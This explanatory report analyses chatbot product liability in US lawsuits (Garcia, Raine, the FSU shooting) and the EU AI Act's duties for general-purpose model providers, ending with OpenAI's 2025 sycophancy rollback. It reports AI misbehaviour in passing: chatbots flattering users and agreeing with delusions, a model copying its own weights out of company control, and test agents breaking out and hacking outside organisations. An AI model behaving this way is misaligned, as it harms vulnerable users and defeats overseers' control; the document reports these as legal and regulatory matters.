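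The classic case against treating information as a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's paper and binding were a product but its ideas were not. The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check what its authors write.

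The court distinguished earlier cases in which judges had treated aeronautical charts as products after pilots relied on faulty ones. It compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product.

A chatbot fits neither comparison well. Someone who asks the fictional Tarn Chat whether two medicines are safe together may rely on the answer as a pilot relies on a chart, but the answer is prose, like the mushroom book. Tarn deserves less sympathy than Putnam in one respect, because it trained the model that wrote the answer, whereas Putnam only distributed another publisher's text. The worry about discouraging ideas still applies, since a developer that had to pay for every wrong answer might stop its model from discussing medicine at all.

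### Lemmon v. Snap and the social media cases

Section 230 also barred most suits against internet companies over what users posted, so claimants began to sue over features instead. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Their parents alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for passing 100, and that Snap knew this.

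In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the company had designed its speed filter itself and could have removed it without altering anyone's messages. The ruling gave claimants a way around Section 230. But the parents had claimed negligent design, so the judges did not need to decide whether Snapchat was a product for strict liability.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered that question in 2023, in federal lawsuits that accused Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube of addicting young users. The companies said their platforms were services, while the claimants wanted each platform treated as a product. She instead assessed each feature separately, asking whether it resembled tangible property or was closer to "ideas, content, and free expression". Claims about weak age checks, poor parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete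 went ahead as product claims. Section 230 barred others, including those about endless feeds and algorithms that promoted compulsive use.

Her method works well for a missing parental control, which is much like a medicine bottle without a child-resistant cap, but less well for a recommendation algorithm, an engineered system whose only visible effect is which posts people see. Not every court took this approach. In *Jacobs v. Meta*, earlier that year, a California court had found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", although it did not consider the recommendation algorithms separately. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases against the social media companies, dismissed the strict liability claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claims continue.

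In March 2026, a jury in one of those state cases, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that addicted young users. Snap and TikTok had settled with the claimant shortly before the trial. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that California should treat platform features as products, calls the verdict a landmark. It may be one for the thousands of similar suits, but it rested on negligence, which suggests that a claimant with good evidence of carelessness can win without showing that a platform is a product.

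### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent test for chatbots came from Florida. In April 2023, at age 14, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. It was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one he felt he had fallen in love with. He also used a character presented as a licensed therapist. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024.

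The company asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025. It argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech and that the app was a service, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides on the litigation. The company made the speech argument against every claim, while a ruling that the app was a service would have removed the strict liability claims.

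In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled under Florida law, which follows the older Second Restatement. The Restatement gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term, so she looked at how other courts had treated software. In 2022, a Florida trial judge had ruled that Lyft's app was a product. The claimant, whom a Lyft driver had hit, alleged that the app had distracted the driver, so the claim concerned a defect in the app, not ideas in it.

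Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaints. Some were about content, such as what the characters had written about sex and suicide. Others were about design:

- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It gave users no way to exclude indecent content.
- It lacked a way to report problems.
- The company had programmed the characters to imitate human mannerisms, such as stammering when nervous.

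She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that the conversations themselves might have caused the harm, but wrote that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

That last step is the weakest part of her reasoning. It is plausible for age checks, since an effective check would have kept a 14-year-old out. But almost any harmful sentence is possible only because of some design choice, so the same reasoning could turn nearly every complaint about content into one about design. Conway counted the mannerisms as design, for example, even though a user encounters a stammer on Character.AI only as words on a screen.

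The ruling also came early in the case, when Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and it does not bind other courts. Judges often require very little to let a product claim past this stage. In *Argast v. Uber Technologies* (2023), a California judge wrote in a tentative ruling that simply alleging Uber's app was a product was enough for the time being. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that intermediate victories like Garcia's might offer "false hope".

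Conway also let negligence claims proceed, so the lawsuit did not depend solely on the app being classed as a product. She reasoned that by releasing the app, the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) notes that she also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component.

In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. The law firm Arnold & Porter, which advises companies on such claims, treats the product question as still open in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). But Chambers and Partners, in its guide for lawyers *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), interprets *Garcia* as confirming that courts are extending the feature-by-feature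 approach from social media to AI systems. One ruling in a case that settled is weak evidence of such a trend, though later claimants have copied Garcia's strategy.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the defence of misuse

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him towards suicide. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), claimed both strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. Lawyers commonly plead both, and the Raines could still have a negligence case if the court decided that ChatGPT was not a product.

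OpenAI answered in November. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company wrote that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes a passage in which the company also blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

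OpenAI based its misuse argument on its terms of use. These banned teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and banned anyone from bypassing its protective measures or using it for suicide or self-harm, as IBTimes UK reports in *Adam Raine*. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a defence that developers had avoided in the earlier suits by teenagers' families.

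In product law, the defence of misuse normally defeats a claim only if the company could not have foreseen the use. OpenAI would struggle to show that here. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), its statement on the lawsuit, describes "safeguards in place to help people, especially teens, when conversations turn sensitive", which shows that the company foresaw such conversations. The terms of use are also a weak basis for blaming a 16-year-old, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

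OpenAI's argument about causation is better. A jury would have to weigh Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and ChatGPT's repeated referrals to help. But if ChatGPT recommended a helpline and also assisted Adam as the Raines allege, a jury could still find that the warnings were no substitute for a safer design. The full transcripts matter more than either side's quotations from them. OpenAI filed them under seal, and by December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

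### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

More families sued OpenAI that autumn. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve California lawsuits, including the Raines', in San Francisco Superior Court as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI supported the grouping, but the Raines opposed it, presumably because their case was older and would have to wait. Murphy also paused further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over, which postponed any decision on the product question.

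The request for coordination included eight of the lawsuits. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The claimants call ChatGPT a "product" throughout the request and object more to its features than to particular sentences it wrote. The features they list are a memory that stores intimate details, human-sounding mannerisms, a tendency to flatter, and constant availability that could replace human company.

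National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service". If that is accurate, the label is consistent with the company's descriptions of ChatGPT as a "software program" in the *Walters* defamation case and as a tool in the dispute with Nippon Life. Each label supports a different defence, and in California the service label would remove strict liability.

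There is a reasonable case for classifying ChatGPT as a service. Users get access, paid or free, but never take possession of anything. OpenAI runs the model on its own computers and keeps changing it. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal.

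The reasons for treating services more leniently apply poorly to ChatGPT. An accountant does individual work for a client, and a court can compare that work with what a competent accountant would have done. OpenAI supplies the same models to hundreds of millions of people, who can't inspect them, and it can spread the cost of injuries across its customers. Those are the usual reasons for strict liability. But each answer depends on what a user has typed, so an answer resembles individual advice more than the model does. A court that follows Gonzalez Rogers could treat the model's general behaviour as a product's design without treating every answer as a product.

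### Google's argument about changing outputs

Google raised another objection to treating chatbots as defective products in May 2026, when it asked a federal court in San Jose to dismiss a suit by a father whose son had died by suicide. It argued that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Unlike a kettle, which can be tested repeatedly, a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day.

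This makes a defect harder to prove, and alignment failures make it harder still, because no engineer wrote code telling the model to agree with a user's delusions, for example. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that developers often do not know precisely why a model produced an answer, while design claims traditionally focus on a particular fault and a feasible alternative.

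But a fault can lie in how often a model does something harmful. If one version of a model encourages delusions in one conversation out of every thousand, and another does so in one out of every hundred thousand, the second is evidence of a safer design. Developers already make such comparisons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because the update had made the model too flattering. A claimant could point to the earlier version as an alternative that OpenAI plainly considered feasible. The claimant would still have to show that the safer version would probably have made a difference to one particular person, which is harder than showing that it behaves better on average.

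### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. State authorities later disclosed that ChatGPT had given him information about timing, location and weapons, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI and the alleged gunman in federal court (*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*).

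In a motion against one of the suits over the FSU shooting, OpenAI first argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that it is not responsible when a criminal uses accurate information and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

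OpenAI's position is stronger here than in the suicide cases because a person deliberately misused the chatbot and the complaint is largely about facts, which *Winter* kept outside product law even when wrong. Under Conway's test, those facts would count as ideas or expressions within the app, but her ruling does not bind the court because the suits are in a different federal district.

The claimants' best answer is probably that a safer system would have noticed where the questions were heading. A developer can build software to connect a user's question about weapons with the same user's question about when a campus is busiest, which a library book on firearms cannot do. Whether OpenAI should have built such software is a natural question for a negligence claim, so the product label may matter less here than what the company could have foreseen.

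The table sorts the main complaints in these lawsuits by how easily a court could separate the design from the words.

| Complaint | Why it looks like design | Why it looks like expression |
|---|---|---|
| No effective age check | Adding one changes who can use the chatbot and leaves its answers alone. | It hardly does, though a check also burdens adults who want to read the answers. |
| A memory that stores intimate details | The developer built the feature and could switch it off. | Stored details affect what the chatbot writes later. |
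| Human mannerisms | The developer chose to make the chatbot seem human. | They appear only as words, and invented characters in novels stammer too. |
| Flattery and agreement with delusions | Training produces the habit, and the developer can measure it across many conversations. | Each instance is a statement about what a user believes. |
| True facts that help a criminal | The developer could look for dangerous patterns in a user's questions. | A book could print the same facts. |

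Alignment failures mostly fall in the fourth row. If courts accept only the clearest design claims, families could sue over a missing age check but not over behaviour the model learned, which would be strange in cases where that behaviour caused most of the harm.

### The free-speech objection

Developers' most serious constitutional argument rests on how courts have treated older media. Judges have repeatedly refused to hold publishers and studios liable for what people did after reading a book or playing a game, including in a suit over *Dungeons & Dragons*. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes "a mountain of case-law precedent" behind Character Technologies' motion in *Garcia*. Damages can suppress speech as effectively as a ban. If a jury could make a developer pay whenever a vulnerable person reacted badly to a dark conversation, developers would have good reason to stop their chatbots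 from discussing grief, suicide or violent fiction with anybody.

The argument relies on readers' right to receive information, not on any right of the chatbot, and Conway accepted that Character Technologies could defend that right on its users' behalf. But she refused to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots with video game characters and social media posts, but in her view it had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves content moderation to a language model.

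Critics have a good reply to Conway. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Bambauer repeats a hypothetical in which Florida bans ChatGPT from producing criticism of its governor. The ban would obviously be unconstitutional, which is hard to explain if the output is not speech of any kind. A reader's interest in a political argument does not depend on who or what wrote it.

Treating a chatbot's output as speech would not end the lawsuits, because the First Amendment does not protect all harm that people do with words. Fraud and malpractice, for example, are often committed through words alone. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide. A chatbot's exchange with one distressed user resembles those calls more than it resembles a novel, which is the same for every reader. Four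 of the coordinated cases allege a violation of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The families will have trouble proving this claim, since they would have to show that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, acted deliberately.

The objection is also much weaker against some claims than others. A rule requiring an age check does not favour or forbid any message, whereas making OpenAI pay damages for supplying true facts about firearms would restrict information that most people use lawfully. In one of the Florida suits, a widow has argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), but she will have to identify conduct other than answering questions.

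### How the states can avoid the product question

State attorneys general can also sue under consumer-protection laws, which forbid deceptive and unfair business practices and generally apply to both goods and services. Florida's law expressly covers both, along with intangible property. A state that sues under such a law can therefore leave open whether a chatbot is a product. It has to prove a deceptive or unfair practice, such as misleading parents about how safe the chatbot was.

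Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026) begins with a reference to OpenAI's parental controls page, followed by the reply "Not so." OpenAI's own marketing became evidence against it, as had happened to Prodigy and Workday. State attorneys general brought further consumer-protection suits in October 2026.

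Families use these laws too, but with more difficulty. The Raines included a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, and Google challenged a similar claim in its May motion. A private claimant under that law must have lost money or property, which is much easier to show for a wasted subscription than for a death. The state's attorney general does not have to show such a loss. A state seeking penalties for false advertising also does not normally need to prove that a chatbot caused a particular suicide, which is the point OpenAI disputes most strongly in the Raines' case.

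The remedies also differ. Penalties usually go to the state, so a successful suit may do little for a bereaved family, but a court can order a company to change its practices. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by third parties. A finding that OpenAI misled parents would easily justify an order to correct its advertising, but it would be a much weaker basis for controlling how the company trains its models. An order that restricted the models' answers would also raise the free-speech objection again.

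## 2025–2026: Who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, but since 2 August 2025 the EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the general-purpose models behind chatbots. A company that trains a model, adapts one or builds one into an app therefore has to work out whether it is the model's provider. It usually makes this judgement itself, and the European Commission may check it later.

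The Act defines a general-purpose model by its range of abilities but excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion became important in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What a provider owes

Article 53 requires every provider to have a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and to keep two sets of documents. The first describes how the provider built, trained and tested the model, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for it. The second is for businesses that build on the model. According to the European Commission, it covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy and the tools needed to connect it to other software. The pharmacy chain, for instance, would learn from it what the fictional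 Tarn's model can and cannot do. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. Providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and protect both the models and the computers that hold them. They must also report serious incidents. In the Commission's view, these include cyberattacks related to the model and cases in which a model copies its own parameters to somewhere outside the company's control, so the reporting duty covers some alignment failures.

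### Two computing thresholds

The Act does not specify how general a model has to be, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a typical large language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. If Tarn's model has 500 billion parameters and Tarn trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the total is about 3×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

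A company can dispute the result in either direction, but only on the basis of the model's abilities. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A smaller model qualifies if it handles many different tasks well.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup>, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. It raised the threshold because the smaller models it had looked at came from universities and research non-profits, and it did not consider those models typical of the ones the Act should cover. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

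The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and presumes that a model above it matches or exceeds the most advanced models in capability. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Tarn would therefore have to notify the Commission long before it had a product to sell.

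With its notification, Tarn may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must provide evidence, such as benchmark results, and comply with the Article 55 duties while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not count as a reason, because the model still poses the risks they are meant to contain. In 2022 OpenAI cited its safeguards to support its claim that GPT-3 was not high-risk, and the Commission has now ruled out the equivalent argument for systemic risk.

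A provider is more likely to succeed in contesting its model's systemic-risk classification as the model ages, because the model is compared with the most advanced ones at the time. The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are great enough. The provider can request a reassessment six months after that decision, but only if it has new reasons.

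### When several companies are involved

Tarn remains the provider of its model even if it uploads the model to another company's repository. When a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission decides such cases individually.

Tarn places its model on the market by selling access through an interface, offering a download or putting the model in a public chatbot. The Commission also counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for other people or affects people's rights in the EU, so a company that keeps its model to itself and sells only the results can still have a provider's duties.

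A developer outside Europe can also avoid being treated as its model's provider. Suppose Tarn supplies its model to an American company, which builds it into a medicines app and launches the app in France. Tarn is the provider of the model even if it has no customers in Europe. But if Tarn has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products, the American company becomes the provider of both the model and the app.

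This rule resembles the clause in the Council's 2022 draft that let developers escape duties by excluding high-risk uses. It is harder to abuse, because the developer gives up the whole EU market and the duties pass to another company instead of disappearing. But that company may be unable to fulfil them. The app's maker never saw Tarn's training data, so it cannot easily summarise it. The rule probably works best as a warning not to bring such a model to Europe. The Commission also did not explain what happens if a developer knows that its customers ignore the exclusion, a problem the 2022 draft addressed.

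Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models it released in April 2025, gave companies based in the EU no rights to the models but allowed people there to use products that others had built with them. The licence probably does not meet the Commission's test, which requires a developer to rule out such products too.

### The one-third rule

Many businesses adapt a model by training it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. The Commission treats such a business as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A business that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

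| Original model | Does the modifier know the figure? | It becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn's model, at 3×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with systemic risk | Yes | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| The same model | No | About 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of 10<sup>25</sup> |
| A smaller model, at 9×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, without systemic risk | Yes | 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| The same smaller model | No | About 3.3×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a third of 10<sup>23</sup> |

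If the pharmacy chain fine-tuned Tarn's model on 100 million tokens of leaflets and pharmacists' answers, it would use about 3×10<sup>20</sup> operations by the same formula, or 1/33,000 of the amount that would make it a provider. It would need more than 3 trillion tokens to reach that amount. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test now and describes it as mainly a rule for the future.

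Under the fallback, a developer that keeps its computing figures secret lowers the threshold for its customers, by a factor of three for Tarn's model and ninety for the smaller one. A customer's legal role can therefore depend on what its supplier chooses to disclose. The rule also measures the computing used to change a model rather than the effect on its behaviour, although a little training can alter that behaviour a great deal.

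A business that modifies a model enough to become a provider has narrower duties than the original developer. It must document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The business must then notify the Commission and perform all the Article 55 duties, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks.

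It can also be unclear who made the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through Tarn's interface, the customer chooses the data, but the training runs on Tarn's computers and Tarn keeps the resulting weights. The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that approach, Tarn could be responsible for a change its customer requested. Courts reasoned similarly about Uber when they considered what the company controlled rather than only what its contracts said.

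### Calling a model open source

A provider that releases a model as open source does not have to prepare documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, since publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

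Under the guidelines, whether a model qualifies as open source depends on its licence and business model, whatever its developer calls it. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and its weights must be public, along with information on its architecture and use. A model does not qualify if its licence limits use to research or requires extra permission above a certain number of monthly users. Meta has called its Llama models open source, but Llama 4 would not qualify because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence.

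To qualify for the exemption, the provider must also not charge for the model indirectly. A model that people can use only on its developer's website, alongside advertisements, does not qualify. Requiring personal data for access also counts as charging, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. The provider may offer optional paid support. It may also narrowly restrict dangerous uses, such as weapons work, without losing the exemption.

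These conditions are strict enough to make the label hard to misuse. Anyone with a copy of the licence can also check them, which is not true of a company's account of its own computing.

### Estimating one's own computing power

Providers choose how to estimate the amount of computing they used. They must document their assumptions, but need only believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. If a company reports 8×10<sup>24</sup> operations, the true figure could be 1.04×10<sup>25</sup>, just above the threshold for systemic risk.

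The rules on what to count leave more room than the margin of error does. For a model with systemic risk, a company must include the computing it used to generate private training data, even for samples it threw away. It may leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one. This technique, called distillation, can produce a very capable model at a fraction of the parent's cost. A distilled model could therefore rival models above 10<sup>25</sup> while staying below it, and the Commission would have to notice and designate it.

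If a company deliberately underestimates, the Commission can fine it for failing to notify, and the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, but the Commission has to find out first. In November 2026 the Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups warned EU leaders that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Their open letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people that autumn, according to a New York Times report that Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

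### Where the model ends and the system begins

The one-third rule applies only to changes to the model itself. Under the definitions Sun and colleagues proposed, the pharmacy chain can rewrite its assistant's instructions and replace its leaflet database without modifying Tarn's model. Attaching a small set of trained weights does modify the model, but by far too little to make the chain its provider.

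No court or regulator has to follow these definitions. The paper proposing them found 83 earlier definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which described a model only by its place in a system. The Commission deals with part of the problem by treating everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model, so Tarn cannot avoid its duties by giving the next version a new name.

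A regulator that acts only on an AI system may leave the problem in the underlying model. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. OpenAI got the service back after adding more information for users. Sun and colleagues point out that this changed the system, while personal data may have remained in the model. The same could happen with an alignment failure. If a regulator ordered the pharmacy chain to add a warning to its assistant, the behavior that caused the problem would remain in Tarn's model and in every other product built on it.

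This distinction also affects who supervises a product. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of a Commission announcement, explains that the AI Office enforces the transparency rules and the ban on certain practices when one company provides both the model and the system. Tarn Chat would therefore fall under the AI Office, but the pharmacy's assistant would not.

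### The code of practice

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help providers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

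Refusing to sign the code did not change Meta's legal category. It has the same duties as any other provider but must show in another way that it meets them, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. The Commission has warned companies in this position to expect more questions. It mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting fines. A company that signs only some chapters gets these advantages only for those chapters.

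### Enforcement from August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

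Businesses that build on a model can now complain to the Commission if its provider breaks the rules, through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The pharmacy chain could use this channel if Tarn refused to give the chain its documentation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September, a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in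 order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission has concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

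Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were being tested. The wording of the definition supports this argument for models that had not yet gone on sale, but much less for models the company already sold.

The Commission's best answer is that some duties clearly begin before release. A provider has to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which can be before training starts. Under the guidelines, a model's life also begins with its main training run, and providers are expected to assess risks from then on. This reading is persuasive for a model awaiting release, since its developer is already preparing to be a provider, but much weaker for an experimental model that the company never releases. If the lawyers are right even about models awaiting release,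 a developer could put off its safety duties by delaying the release, including when the model could already break into other companies' computers.

The Commission promised to review its guidelines in light of enforcement, but it does not appear to have revised them by early December 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's own text is dated 18 July 2025, and the update describes the same 10<sup>23</sup> threshold. A revision could state more plainly how the Commission treats models in testing, but it would not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

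## 2023–2026: Failures in products built on another company's model

The duties that the Commission began enforcing in August 2026 concern the model, but many people use a model only through a product that another company has built on it. If the product misbehaves because of something the model learned, neither company can easily explain why, because the developer that trained the model may never see how people use the product, and the business that sells the product can't inspect the training.

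Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, called the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. If the pharmacy chain hired a web agency, and the agency reached the fictional Tarn's model through a cloud company, Tarn might not know that the pharmacy existed. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the model was trained and how it is used, so Cobbe and colleagues doubted that any company in such a chain could do one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that outside researchers have also documented few of the relationships between these companies.

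Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the draft AI Act. Under the draft, a customer that used a model for a purpose its developer had not intended could have become responsible for how the developer had trained it. The customer could not have met that duty and might have falsely claimed to. The final Act partly solves this by requiring documentation from model developers, but Tarn can document only the faults it knows about, and alignment failures often surprise the developer too.

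When an accident has several possible causes, a standard answer among lawyers and economists is that whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost should pay for it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". A carmaker, for instance, can fit sound brakes more cheaply than each buyer can inspect them. The principle works best when one party could clearly have prevented the harm more cheaply than the others and knew enough to do so. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a looser test, which divides responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This test allows for shared fault but makes it harder for companies to predict what they will owe.

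### An inherited fault: the flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and had made several other changes. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

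OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night, which reduced much of the effect, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

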